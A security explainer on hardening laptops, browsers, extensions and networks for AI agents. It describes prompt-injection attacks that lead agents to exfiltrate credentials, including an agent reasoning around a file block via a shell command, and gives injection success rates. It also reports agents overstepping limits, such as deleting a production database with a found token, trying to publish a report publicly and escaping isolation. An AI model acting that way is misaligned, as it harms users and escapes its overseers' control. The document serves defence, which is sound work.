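# Endpoint, browser and network hardening for AI agents

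## How do AI agents expose the devices and networks they work on?

Hardening a computer system means removing access and functions it does not need, so that an attacker or a fault can do less damage. An AI agent is a program in which a language model receives a goal, chooses the steps towards it and carries them out with tools that can run commands, edit files, open web pages or send mail. Hardening for AI agents covers the laptops they run on, the browsers and accounts they use, and the network connections they open.

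In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder advised that every program should run with the least privilege its job requires, and that a system should start from no access and add permissions. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), a paper on coding agents, describes how these agents do the opposite. Once a developer installs one, it inherits that person's files, credentials and network access, and then it takes in text from strangers. Developers accept this because the access makes the agent useful. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledges in *How we contain Claude across products* that a coding agent without files, a command line and a network connection would be of limited use.

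### One agent on one laptop

A developer might ask a coding agent to fix a failing test in a repository, the folder that holds a project's code and its history. She might also ask it to check the repaired page in her browser, note the change in a shared document and email the team.

The work begins on an endpoint, which is a laptop, phone or workstation that a person or an agent uses. The agent runs under the developer's user account, so it can open the project and usually much of the rest of her disk, including files where command-line tools keep access keys. If her employer centrally controls the laptop's software, settings and updates, the laptop is a managed device. The employer can decide which agents may run on it and which of their safety settings she cannot switch off.

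For the browser step, the agent needs a browser extension, an add-on that can read or change the pages it has permission to access. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, the agent opens tabs that share the browser's login state. It can therefore use any site where the developer is already signed in, such as Gmail or Google Docs, without being given her password. It can also attach files from her disk to upload fields. Her employer can reduce this exposure by permitting only certain extensions and limiting the sites on which they work. Claude Code itself refuses to upload files whose names or folders suggest credentials. It also ignores any setting inside a repository that tries to turn the browser connection on, since otherwise a stranger's code could connect the agent to her accounts.

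She could also connect her mail and files directly through an OAuth grant, which is a user's or administrator's permission for an application to act on an account without holding its password. The grant's scope determines which data and functions the application can use. For example, it may allow reading mail but not sending it. Many applications also receive a refresh token, a long-lived credential that lets them obtain new access without asking the user again. If the application runs on its maker's servers, the token is stored there too, so the application keeps its access after she closes her laptop. Administrators can limit this access by deciding which applications may receive grants, and with what scope.

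To repair the test, the agent writes commands and runs them. The code-executing runtime is the environment where they run, which may be the laptop itself or a rented machine in the cloud. A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, processes and networks the code inside it can reach. Products set these limits differently. By default, commands in the sandbox Anthropic offers for Claude Code can read nearly the whole computer but write only inside the project folder. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, starts with network access off. A company that runs agents in the cloud can also give them a separate network project, meaning a cloud project, account or subscription with its own network, identities and permissions. This separates a misbehaving program from the systems that serve customers.

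Egress is traffic that leaves a device, sandbox or network. A default-deny rule blocks every connection except those expressly allowed, and an allowlist is a list of permitted destinations, extensions or applications. *Network egress control* (2026), a guide from the consultancy Stride, advises against relying on a list of forbidden addresses because nobody can name every destination an attacker might use. *Running Codex safely* describes OpenAI's mixed rule for its own staff, which allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

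An egress proxy usually enforces such rules. Outbound requests must pass through it, and it can inspect, refuse or log them. It can also hold credentials. For stricter deployments, Anthropic recommends that the agent send its request without a key and that a proxy outside the sandbox add the key, so code inside the sandbox never has access to it. Even a short allowlist may leave a transitive path, an indirect route to a forbidden destination through an allowed service. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026) gives the example of using a trusted package service, from which developers download ready-made code, as a relay.

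File limits and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic warns that a compromised agent could send the developer's private keys to an outsider if it had no network limit, and could tamper with the system to regain network access if it had no file limit.

### Where the harm starts

Harm can start with a tool that the developer installed, if its maker is malicious or an attacker has taken it over. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate with counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, mail and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action. Security engineers call this a "confused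 deputy" attack, in which someone who lacks authority gets a program that has it to act on their behalf.

Checking a tool before installation helps less when the tool runs on someone else's server. Anthropic points out that the server's operator can change the tool's behaviour at any time after the user has approved it. The breach at Vercel, a cloud company, began with an AI tool connected to a work account.

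An agent whose tools are all sound can still go wrong because of something it reads. Prompt injection is text in a page, file or message that an agent mistakes for instructions. In the developer's repository, it could be a sentence in the README, the file that introduces a project to newcomers. Simon Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that language models are vulnerable because the user's request and the file's contents reach them as a single sequence, and they cannot reliably tell which parts carry authority.

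*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) cites tests by Liu and colleagues in which such attacks succeeded up to 84% of the time against coding editors in commercial use. Newer models are far more resistant to them. Anthropic reports that on one benchmark, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5 to 6% of cases when they could adapt over a hundred tries.

Training a model to distrust files and web pages does little when the malicious instruction comes through the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher persuaded a colleague by email to paste a prepared prompt into Claude Code. Among routine set-up steps, the prompt asked the agent to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. To the model, this was an ordinary request from its user, so a filter had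 nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outbound network traffic would have prevented this.

An agent can also exceed its task without an attacker's involvement. In April 2026, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental-management platform. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, an employee of the database's cloud host, Railway, reports that the agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem when it found a long-lived access token on the user's disk. The token covered the entire account, and the agent used it to delete the storage volume. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway recovered the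 data, apparently in full.

In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on an assistant that removed another customer from a waiting list while booking gym classes. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not undo it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent at the company that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check stopped it. In July 2026 OpenAI models under test went much further, getting past their isolation and into the systems of the AI-hosting company Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

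It is hard to say how common this is. Anthropic used a model to grade Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. When users approved actions by hand, 6.3% of the sessions contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. When an automated classifier approved actions, the share was 2.4%. Because the sample included only flagged sessions, neither figure is the rate for everyday use.

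The design of a sandbox hardly depends on why an agent turns harmful. *SideKernel* (2026), a paper on isolating coding agents on Apple computers, treats the agent as the adversary, whatever turned it hostile, and aims to protect the host machine and the outside world from it. Other controls depend on the cause. For example, vetting extensions would not have helped PocketOS, because every tool there worked as its maker intended.

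### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

In his essay, Willison argues that data theft becomes a risk when an agent has access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker could have written, and a way to send data out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The developer's agent has all three features. Suppose the README contains a hidden instruction to collect access keys and send them to an unknown address. If the agent follows it, the attacker gets the keys from her disk without having to break into her computer.

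An attacker gains less when the agent has no access to private data. If the agent works in a sandbox that contains only a copy of the repository and keys to a test account, it still obeys the hidden instruction, but the attacker receives keys that give access to nothing valuable. Willison recommends a similar setup for coding agents, in which any credentials they can see belong to non-production accounts with strict spending limits. This is only a partial remedy when the code is confidential, because the agent has to read it.

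Removing the untrusted content would mean letting the agent read only what colleagues have already checked, so the hidden instruction would never reach it. Few development teams could work like that for long, because a coding agent spends much of its time on outside packages, bug reports and documentation.

If the employer closes the outbound path instead, the agent still reads the README, collects the real keys and tries to send them, but the proxy refuses the connection and the keys stay on the laptop. Willison considers outbound access by far the easiest of the conditions to restrict without making the agent much less useful. Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting from OpenAI, is based on the same idea. It limits outbound requests, but injected text can still reach the model and distort its answers. A misled agent could still write a flaw into the developer's project, which she might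 later publish herself.

Closing the path also takes more than switching off the network in a sandbox. Willison notes that a tool can leak data by loading an image from a chosen address or by displaying a link for the user to click. Anthropic says the sandbox in Claude Code covers shell commands and the programs they start. The developer's agent also has access to her browser and mail, and it could send the keys out through either one even if the sandbox worked perfectly.

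Willison's test concerns theft and is little help in assessing the risk of destruction. The PocketOS agent deleted data without being prompted by hostile text, and it leaked nothing. An allowlist would not have blocked the deletion request, because PocketOS's list would surely have included Railway. Limiting the agent's token to one project or to a test environment could have protected the production database, as could a delay before deletion. Railway's dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours, and Abdelwahab reports that Railway has since extended this delay to the interface the agent used.

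### How agents differ from ordinary software

An AI agent generates its actions as it runs, based on its goal and whatever it has just read, so a reviewer can't work out what it may do by reading its code, as they could with a conventional program. A rule attached to a single tool is therefore a weak barrier. In a November 2025 demonstration that Willison describes, the security firm PromptArmor planted instructions on a web page for Google's coding tool Antigravity to read. The file-reading tools blocked access to a protected file of credentials, but the agent reasoned that a shell command might work and used one to read the file. A limit that the operating system enforces on every process would have covered both the file-reading tools and the shell command.

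The agent also acts with its user's authority, and the services it contacts often cannot distinguish its requests from the user's. Railway's systems carried out the deletion request because the token was valid, just as they would have for a developer's script.

Agents also act quickly. The system that intruded on Hugging Face carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios. Abdelwahab observes that an agent that makes a mistake with a database tends to carry on and can make matters worse while trying to repair it, whereas a person who notices a mistake usually stops and asks for help.

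Asking users to approve each action is a poor safeguard. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of the requests they see. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the company also ran a controlled study in which 1,053 paid testers were each shown one plainly dangerous command during a coding session. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check, which the company was about to make the default, blocked 89% of the same commands.

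## What can a browser extension see, and how can extensions be restricted?

Most users approve a browser extension's access once, when they install it. The extension then runs in the same browser as their mail, their employer's internal sites and their conversations with AI chatbots. The approval usually carries over to later versions, which may behave quite differently.

### How an extension gets its access

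Every extension has a manifest, a file in which its developer lists the access the extension needs. Chrome shows warnings for some of these entries, which the user must accept. Microsoft Edge shares Chrome's open-source base, Chromium, so its extensions work largely the same way.

Host permissions determine which sites an extension can reach, from a single site to the whole web. According to Google's developer documentation, a host permission lets the extension read the address and title of any tab open on a matching site and insert scripts into the page. With further permissions, the extension can also access the site's cookies and the data sent between the page and its server.

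A content script, which an extension runs inside a web page, can read roughly what the user can read there. If she has signed in to her email, the script can copy the open message without knowing her password. An extension needs a host permission to insert a content script at runtime, but not if its manifest lists the script and the sites where it should run. Chrome warns the user in both cases, but an administrator who checked only host permissions could overlook an extension that reads every page.

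Access to tabs is a separate permission, and Chrome's warning for it is "Read your browsing history". Google's *Declare permissions and warn users* explains this wording. An extension may be designed only to open new tabs, but the same functions give it the address of every tab that opens. Addresses can contain search terms, the names of internal systems and occasionally the tokens that keep a user signed in.

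Cookies are small records that a site uses to recognise a signed-in user, so anyone who copies the right one may be able to enter her account. Google's list of permissions gives no separate warning for the cookies permission. According to Google's *Permission warning guidelines*, Chrome also drops the tabs warning when an extension requests access to all sites. Someone installing an ad blocker may therefore see one broad sentence about her data on all websites, and would need to know the permission system well to work out what it covers.

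Some extensions need much less access. The "activeTab" permission gives temporary access to the current page after the user activates the extension, which is enough for a tool that summarises an article on request. An ad blocker has to act on each page as it loads, so it can't rely on this permission.

Browsers normally update extensions automatically. If a new version adds a permission that carries a warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts the new permission. An update that only changes how the extension uses its existing permissions installs without a prompt, so the maker of an ad blocker with access to every site can add code that reads chatbot conversations.

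### Extensions that collected AI conversations

Urban VPN Proxy is a free extension that routes a user's traffic through other servers. Until July 2025, it did not collect AI conversations. In December 2025, Koi Security, a company that analyses extensions, reported that version 5.5.0, released on 9 July, had added this collection and switched it on by default.

When a user opened ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or one of five other AI services, the extension inserted a script written for that service. The script replaced the browser functions that the page uses to exchange data with its server, so every prompt and answer passed through the extension's code. The extension then sent the text to the publisher's servers, along with timestamps, conversation identifiers and the name of the model. It did this even with the VPN off, and users could stop it only by uninstalling the extension.

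The publisher did disclose some of this. Its set-up screen mentioned "ChatAI communication" but presented the processing as protection. The privacy policy allowed the use of prompts for marketing analytics and described sharing browsing data with BiScience, an affiliated data broker. People who had installed the extension before July never saw the new set-up screen. Even employees who read both disclosures could hardly have consented on behalf of an employer whose code they pasted into a chatbot.

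Koi found the same code in four of the publisher's products, including an ad blocker, each with a Chrome and an Edge version. The eight listings had just over 8 million users in total, 6 million of whom had Urban VPN Proxy in Chrome. The Hacker News' *Featured Chrome Browser Extension* (2025) reports that all four products were gone from the Chrome store by 18 December and from the Edge store by 23 December. Koi's researcher could not tell whether Google or the publisher had removed the Chrome versions.

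Urban VPN belonged to an identifiable company, but the two extensions in OX Security's *900K Users Compromised* imitated a legitimate product, AITOPIA's sidebar for chatting with several AI models beside any web page. One had more than 600,000 users and the other more than 300,000. Both provided a working sidebar and asked for consent to collect "anonymous, non-identifiable analytics data".

These extensions collected the full text of conversations with ChatGPT and DeepSeek. They read it from the page, whereas Urban VPN's script intercepted network traffic. They recognised the two services by their addresses, found the messages and saved both sides of the conversation on the user's computer. Every 30 minutes they sent the saved text to the attackers' server, together with the addresses of all Chrome tabs. Uninstalling one extension opened a tab promoting the other.

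OX reported both extensions to Google on 29 December 2025, but both were still available a day later. The Hacker News then found that the larger one had lost its "Featured" badge, though people could still download it. SecurityWeek's *Chrome Extensions With 900,000 Downloads Caught Stealing AI Chats* later reported that both were no longer in the store and advised users to remove any installed copies.

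Microsoft also investigated the two extensions and reported in March 2026 that users could at first switch off the data collection, but later updates switched it back on. It also found that in some cases "agentic" browsers, which an AI agent can operate, had downloaded the extensions without the user's explicit approval. Relying on staff to choose extensions carefully doesn't protect a company if an agent chooses them.

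G DATA's *Browser Spy-Ons* (2026), published on 3 June, examines three extensions. The first is Urban VPN, where G DATA confirmed Koi's account of the collecting script. The second is Smart Sidebar, which had over 400,000 users. G DATA captured the data Smart Sidebar sent out during a ChatGPT session and found the conversation in it. Smart Sidebar has the same identifier as the larger of OX's two extensions, so it is the same extension under another name, and adding its users to OX's total would count many people twice.

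The third, Chat AI, had more than 70,000 users. It displays a chat window from an outside website, and G DATA showed that the extension and the site exchange messages, though that alone does not prove theft. Stronger evidence comes from *AiFrame*, in which Kahllon, of the browser-security company LayerX, found the same design in 30 extensions with over 260,000 users in total. In the one he analysed closely, the outside site could make the extension extract the text of whatever page the user had open and send it back. Fifteen of the 30 also read email text in Gmail.

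An extension that relies on a remote server can change its behavior after approval without an update or another store review. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026) describes a fake ChatGPT ad blocker that fetched new rules from the internet every hour. In June 2026, researchers found two ad blockers with about 90,000 users that did block ads but also recorded conversations on AI services. According to Notebookcheck's *Malicious ad-blocker extensions caught secretly reading users' AI chats*, the ad blockers' operators could add Meta AI to the list of recorded services through a remote setting.

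More examples appeared over the summer. ThaiCERT's *Fake Chrome Extension Impersonating Perplexity AI Found Capturing Users' Search Data* (2026) describes an extension that recorded every character typed into the address bar. Google removed it after Microsoft discovered it. 24 Канал's *Шпион в браузере* (2026), from Ukraine, reports on a tool for improving prompts that had about 100,000 users and took conversations from nine AI platforms.

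Well-known companies do this too. The security firm Secure Annex found that the browser extension of Similarweb, a web-analytics company, had been able to monitor AI conversations since May 2025. Similarweb added a full notice of this in an update on 1 January 2026. John Tuckner of Secure Annex expects more extension makers to follow, because marketing companies can supply them with ready-made code. A clear notice changes little for an employer, because confidential text still leaves the company.

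### Installs, victims and badges

The figures of 900,000 and 8 million are totals of the stores' user counts. None of these investigations counted the people whose conversations reached an operator. The totals include people who installed a sidebar and never opened ChatGPT, and Koi's total counts twice anyone who had Urban VPN in both Chrome and Edge. Both figures leave out people who had removed an extension before the researchers looked. SecurityWeek hedged, describing the 900,000 downloads as "potentially impacting as many users".

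Microsoft has the best evidence that the fake sidebars reached workplaces. It used its security software to confirm their activity in more than 20,000 enterprise tenants, which are organisations' accounts for its cloud services. The count does not show how much text left each organisation.

The "Featured" badge did not protect users. Google says that its staff review an extension before awarding the badge, yet Urban VPN Proxy, the larger fake sidebar, Chat AI and several others in Kahllon's group all had it. Koi argues that Google's reviewers either missed the code that collected conversations or saw it and did not object. Koi does not establish when the review of Urban VPN took place, so the reviewers may instead have examined a version before 5.5.0, and that review would not cover later versions.

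All these extensions collected data, but permission to read a page often includes permission to change it. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) reports that researchers used a single extension to take over browsers' built-in AI features.

### What an employer can block

Chrome and Edge both have an ExtensionSettings policy that lets administrators control extensions across a company. Google's *Configure ExtensionSettings policy* lists its fields. The policy identifies each extension by a 32-letter string that stays the same across versions, and an asterisk covers every extension without its own entry.

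Suppose the developer's employer wants to allow one extension, a grammar checker, and nothing else. Its policy might look like this, with an invented identifier for the grammar checker:

```json
{
  "*": {
    "installation_mode": "blocked",
    "blocked_install_message": "Ask the IT desk to review this extension."
  },
  "abcdefghijklmnopabcdefghijklmnop": {
    "installation_mode": "allowed",
    "minimum_version_required": "3.2.0",
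    "blocked_permissions": ["cookies", "debugger", "history"],
    "runtime_blocked_hosts": [
      "*://*.chatgpt.com",
      "*://*.claude.ai",
      "*://*.corp.example.com"
    ]
  },
  "fnmihdojmnkclgjpcoonokmkhjpjechg": {
    "installation_mode": "removed"
  }
}
```

The first "installation_mode" line blocks every extension the employer has not listed. It would have kept out Urban VPN, the fake sidebars and the ad blockers unless someone had approved them. The message beneath it only helps employees find out whom to ask when an extension is blocked.

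The next entry makes the exception for the grammar checker by its identifier, so a copycat with the same name and logo remains blocked. The minimum version disables copies older than 3.2.0, which is useful if that release fixed a security flaw, but it would not block a harmful version 3.3.0.

The "blocked_permissions" line denies the grammar checker access to cookies, browsing history and Chrome's debugging functions, which can read and change data on any site. If the extension requires one of these permissions, the user can't install it, and an installed copy won't load. If the permission is optional, the extension installs, but Chrome refuses the permission when the extension requests it.

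The "runtime_blocked_hosts" lines bar the extension from two chatbots and the company's internal sites. Chromium's *Extension Settings Full Description* explains that a barred extension cannot insert scripts, read or change cookies, or view or alter web requests on those sites. If the grammar checker's maker added a data-collecting script like Urban VPN's, the script would not run on ChatGPT or Claude, but it could still run on a chatbot the employer had forgotten to list.

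The last entry removes the larger of OX's two fake sidebars from any computer that already has it. The general block would stop new installations, but Microsoft notes that adding an installed extension to Edge's blocklist disables it without removing it. An employer can remove all unlisted extensions by setting the asterisk entry itself to "removed", but staff would lose any they use.

Microsoft explains in its guide for Edge that an extension takes its settings from only one entry. If the employer had put the blocked sites under the asterisk, they would not have applied to the grammar checker, the only extension allowed to run, because it has its own entry. Each approved extension therefore needs its own list of blocked sites and permissions.

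The list of blocked sites holds up to 100 entries, and the browser discards the rest. A company with more sensitive sites than that can instead block every site with the pattern `*://*` and use `runtime_allowed_hosts` to list the few where the extension may work. This default-deny approach suits an extension that staff need on only one or two sites.

Edge users can also install extensions from the Chrome store, so one listing for each fake sidebar reached both browsers. An administrator can block a store by its update address and still allow specific extensions from it.

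### Allowlists or permission rules?

Google advises most organisations to manage extensions by permissions and site access, with a small blocklist, because long lists take a lot of work. Staff may then install any extension that does not need a banned permission, and no extension can access the sites the company has named.

The 2025 cases show how much this depends on the list of sites. A ban on the "proxy" permission would probably have kept out Urban VPN Proxy, which has to redirect traffic, but not necessarily the same publisher's ad blocker. Banning the "cookies" or "history" permission would not necessarily stop an extension that reads conversations from the page. Blocking extensions on the chatbots' sites would have protected the conversations if the company had done so before July 2025. Even then, the fake sidebars could have kept collecting the addresses of other pages.

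An allowlist requires less foresight than a blocklist, which misses harmful extensions that nobody has listed yet, just as it misses unlisted network addresses. Kahllon describes an extension that disappeared from the Chrome store on 6 February 2025 and returned two weeks later as an exact copy with a new name and identifier. An allowlist with site restrictions on each approved extension is safer for a company whose staff or agents handle confidential data.

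### When an approved extension turns harmful

An allowlist entry approves an extension's identifier, but the code behind it can change. Someone who buys a popular extension also gets its place on every company allowlist that includes it. *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Deliver a Wallet Drainer and Credential-Stealing Payloads* (Zanki, August 2026) describes extensions that stole passwords and cryptocurrency. TechSpot's *Popular Chrome extensions were quietly weaponized to steal crypto from 80,000 users* (2026) indicates roughly how many people had them installed.

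A company can respond by controlling updates. By default, an extension updates from the address in its own manifest, even if the company's policy named a different address for the first installation. Google's *Set Chrome app and extension policies (Windows)* describes a setting, "override_update_url", that makes the browser use the policy's address for updates as well. If the company runs the server at that address, it can test each new version before staff receive it.

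A company that freezes an extension's version must pass on security fixes itself, and a slow reviewer leaves everyone on a version with known flaws. Google advises companies against running their own download sites, which it says can be less secure than the Chrome store. Freezing the version also does not protect against an extension that takes its instructions from a server, as Kahllon's 30 extensions did.

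Site restrictions are more effective here because they apply regardless of who owns the extension or where its instructions come from. A grammar checker that becomes malicious still can't read the internal sites on its blocked list, but it can read everything else its permissions cover. For that reason, Kahllon recommends monitoring extensions as they run as well as reviewing them before installation. It makes sense to start with the extensions that can access every site.

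### Personal profiles

Companies can attach Chrome policies to their employees' work accounts, but Google's *Set Chrome policies for users or browsers* warns that these do not apply when someone signs in with a personal Gmail account. The developer could open a second profile under her personal account on her work laptop, install any sidebar she liked and paste company code into a chatbot.

The remedy is to enrol the browser itself, so that the policy applies on that computer whether or not anyone signs in. In Edge, the employer also has to prevent profiles signed in with a Microsoft account, the type people usually hold privately, on work machines, because Microsoft's reference page for ExtensionSettings states that the policy does not apply to them. These measures don't cover home computers, and whether someone can open company systems from one depends on device enrolment.

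### The burden on staff

With a strict list of approved extensions, someone has to review each request, and until then an employee may lack a tool she needs for work. People with accessibility needs may depend on an extension that nobody in IT has heard of.

The block message can tell people where to request approval. All about Microsoft Intune, a blog for administrators, shows how staff can request a blocked extension in Edge and add it themselves once it is approved. Reviewers can save time by approving an extension for only a few named sites, since it then needs less scrutiny than one that can read every page. Quick decisions also help security, because an employee who waits weeks for an answer may well install the extension in a personal profile instead.

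## What changes when the agent itself uses the browser?

The extensions that recorded chatbot conversations copied what users typed and read, but a browser agent also acts in the user's name by clicking, filling in forms, downloading files and moving between sites. Anthropic points out that every page, embedded document, advertisement and script the agent encounters could carry an injected instruction, and that an attacker who influences the agent could make it take many different actions.

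### Logins and network paths

Some agents, such as Claude in Chrome, run as a browser extension. They work in the user's own browser profile, with her logins. Their requests to websites leave from her laptop, and her employer's egress proxy handles them like her own browsing. The company that runs the model also receives the text or a screenshot of each page, which the model needs to choose its next step.

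Other agents are part of the browser. Google offers Gemini in Chrome, while OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet are browsers built around an assistant. An agent working in the user's own windows uses her logins and network connection, just as an extension would. But the browser's maker can build in limits that the model cannot change. Employers have less control through the ExtensionSettings policy, because its list of blocked sites applies only to extensions, and a built-in feature is generally not an extension.

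A remote browser runs on a rented machine, usually in a data centre, and the user watches or directs it from her own screen. It starts without her logins. If she wants it to read her mail, she has to sign in there, which leaves the logged-in session on the provider's machine. Its traffic reaches websites from the provider's network. Only the connection to the provider passes through her employer's proxy, so the proxy can block the whole service but not individual sites the agent visits. A company that operates its own remote browsers can route them through its own proxy.

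### Why website separation does not stop an agent

Browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which stops a script from one origin (roughly, one website address) from reading another origin's data. Chrome adds Site Isolation, which runs different sites in separate processes. A malicious forum page in one tab therefore can't read email open in another.

These rules restrict the code inside pages, but an agent works from outside the pages, as a person does. Suppose the developer asks her agent to compare two software packages, and a review on a forum contains a hidden instruction to copy her latest messages into the forum's reply box. The forum's script could not open her mail, but the agent can open it with her session, read the messages, return to the forum and type them in. The browser treats this as a signed-in user visiting two sites, because the model, rather than a script, carried the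 data between them.

Parker (2025), a member of Chrome's security team, calls this "effectively a Site Isolation bypass" in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*. Parker adds that the consequences can be severe in a local browser, where the agent can reach the user's signed-in accounts.

An attacker can target many agents at once without picking a victim. In an example from Anthropic, the attacker sends one email with hidden text to a thousand inboxes, and it can compromise every agent that summarises those inboxes.

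Other extensions in the same browser can also be used to attack the agent. An extension with permission to change a page can insert text for the agent to read. If the agent follows instructions in that text, an extension with access to one site indirectly gains access to others. A browser flaw might also let an extension tamper with the assistant's panel and control it more directly. The Hacker News described research in which a single extension was enough to take over the AI features of several browsers. The simplest precaution is to run the agent in a profile with no other extensions.

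### How often injection succeeds

For its September 2026 system card on Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic used 110 browser scenarios, each with an injection attack that the model was sure to encounter. Professional red-teamers developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then tried them on newer models, with ten attempts per scenario. The models ran in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, and a program checked whether each attack succeeded.

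| Model | Successful attempts, no injection safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success | Successful attempts, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 0.09% |

Auto mode uses a filter to look for injected instructions in what the model reads and a classifier to block dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both. Cowork always runs the filter, so no customer uses the unprotected configuration. However, Anthropic gives no browser figure for the filter alone, which is the protection people have when they use Cowork without auto mode.

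Zero successes in 1,100 attempts is a strong result, but it doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. If the attempts were independent, the success rate for attacks of this kind could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the email to a thousand inboxes would compromise about three agents. But ten attempts at the same scenario are not really independent, and calculating from the 110 scenarios instead raises the limit to nearer 3%.

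The attackers also had no chance to adapt to the newer models or to auto mode. Anthropic's coding tests show how much this can matter. The security firm Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Against Opus 5 without the filter, 2.68% of attempts succeeded. A stronger version of the attacker, with longer and more varied training, succeeded in 90.93%. The filter cut that to 18.21%. Anthropic considers this test far easier for attackers than real life, where they seldom know the exact task or get hundreds of tries unnoticed. That is a good reason not to read 90.93% as a forecast, but the browser test favors the defender.

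An attack may reach a different model from the one the customer selected. Fable 5.1 passes some requests to older models when a safety classifier for cybersecurity or biology intervenes. This happened in about 16% of the browser attempts, and those attempts accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks, 20 of them against Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic checked all the successful attacks by hand and found only low-severity cases.

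Attack success rates have fallen quickly. In 2025, Anthropic tested its Chrome extension with an attacker that tried and combined many known techniques, and reported significant progress since the first preview. The larger drop came in 2026. Anthropic's July system card for Opus 5 reports tests on 129 browser scenarios, with a success rate of 31.5% against Opus 4.8 and 3.70% against Opus 5, both with extended reasoning and without safeguards. With auto mode, the rates were 0.08% and zero. These scenarios differ from the September set, so the two sets of percentages aren't directly comparable.

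A more capable model is not necessarily harder to fool. Unprotected July attempts succeeded 29.7% of the time against Claude Mythos 5, compared with 0.93% against Sonnet 5.

Attackers used to be much more likely to succeed if they could try repeatedly. VentureBeat reports attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, when it operated a graphical interface, a task close to browsing. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Over 200 attempts, the chance of a breach was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

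Comparable browser figures from other developers are harder to find. Parker says that Google's automated tests measure how often attacks succeed, but he gives no number. Gray Swan's benchmark compares developers' models on coding, tool use and graphical interfaces, but it has no separate browser category. In the results Anthropic published in September, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company. For most of the other models, the success rate was between 24% and 53%. The other companies' models may or may not have had extra safeguards switched on.

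Outside researchers have continued to break AI browsers. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that LayerX got several of them, including Atlas and Comet, to bypass their guardrails. A few days later, *Yet another research breaks the hype bubble for AI browsers* (Priyadarshini, 2026) described a test of seven products, four of which were vulnerable to attacks that extract personal data. These findings show that an attack existed for each affected product, but not how often it would work.

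The September figures support only the claim that known attacks rarely get through one company's full set of safeguards. The Decoder went further and suggested that Opus 5 might have solved injection in the browser, though it also noted that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

Users can also introduce hostile text themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model roughly matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in the card, except with some malicious instructions. According to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), the weakness concerns text that staff paste in. Someone who copies a passage from a suspicious page into the agent's chat box may therefore get less protection than if the agent had read the page itself.

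### Chrome's design

Google's design for agent security in Chrome, published in December 2025, assumes that the model planning the task is inherently vulnerable because it has to read untrusted pages. Parker describes several checks around this planning model, some based on fixed rules and others on a model's judgement.

The User Alignment Critic is a separate model that checks each action before the browser carries it out. It receives a description of the proposed action but not the raw content of the page, so text hidden in the page cannot reach it directly. If the action doesn't serve the user's goal, the critic vetoes it and the planner has to try again. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user. Because the critic is isolated from the page, it also has less context for judging the action. If an injection makes the agent choose the wrong one of two similar products,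 that choice might still look consistent with a request to go shopping.

Agent Origin Sets restore some of the separation between websites. For each task, a gating function that receives no untrusted content selects the relevant sites. The agent can read all of these sites, but can click and type on only some of them. If the user wants the ingredients of a recipe in her shopping basket, the recipe site can be read-only and the shop writable. Her mail site is in neither group, so an instruction hidden in the recipe cannot get the agent to open it. Chrome also withholds embedded frames, such as advertisements, from the agent when they come from sites outside the list.

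The agent needs approval to add a new site during the task. A fixed rule also allows web addresses that the model composes only if they are known and public, since opening an invented address could leak private data.

The first version had only the list of sites where the agent could both read and act, so it couldn't yet make the recipe site read-only. Google planned to adjust the system after seeing how it affected users' tasks.

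Site limits help little when the hostile text, the private data and a means of sending that data out are all on the same site. If the user asks the agent to answer her unread mail, it must be able to read her messages and send replies. One of those messages could contain the injection. The gating function would correctly allow the mail site, leaving the critic, the user, and a classifier that scans each page for injections to stop the attack.

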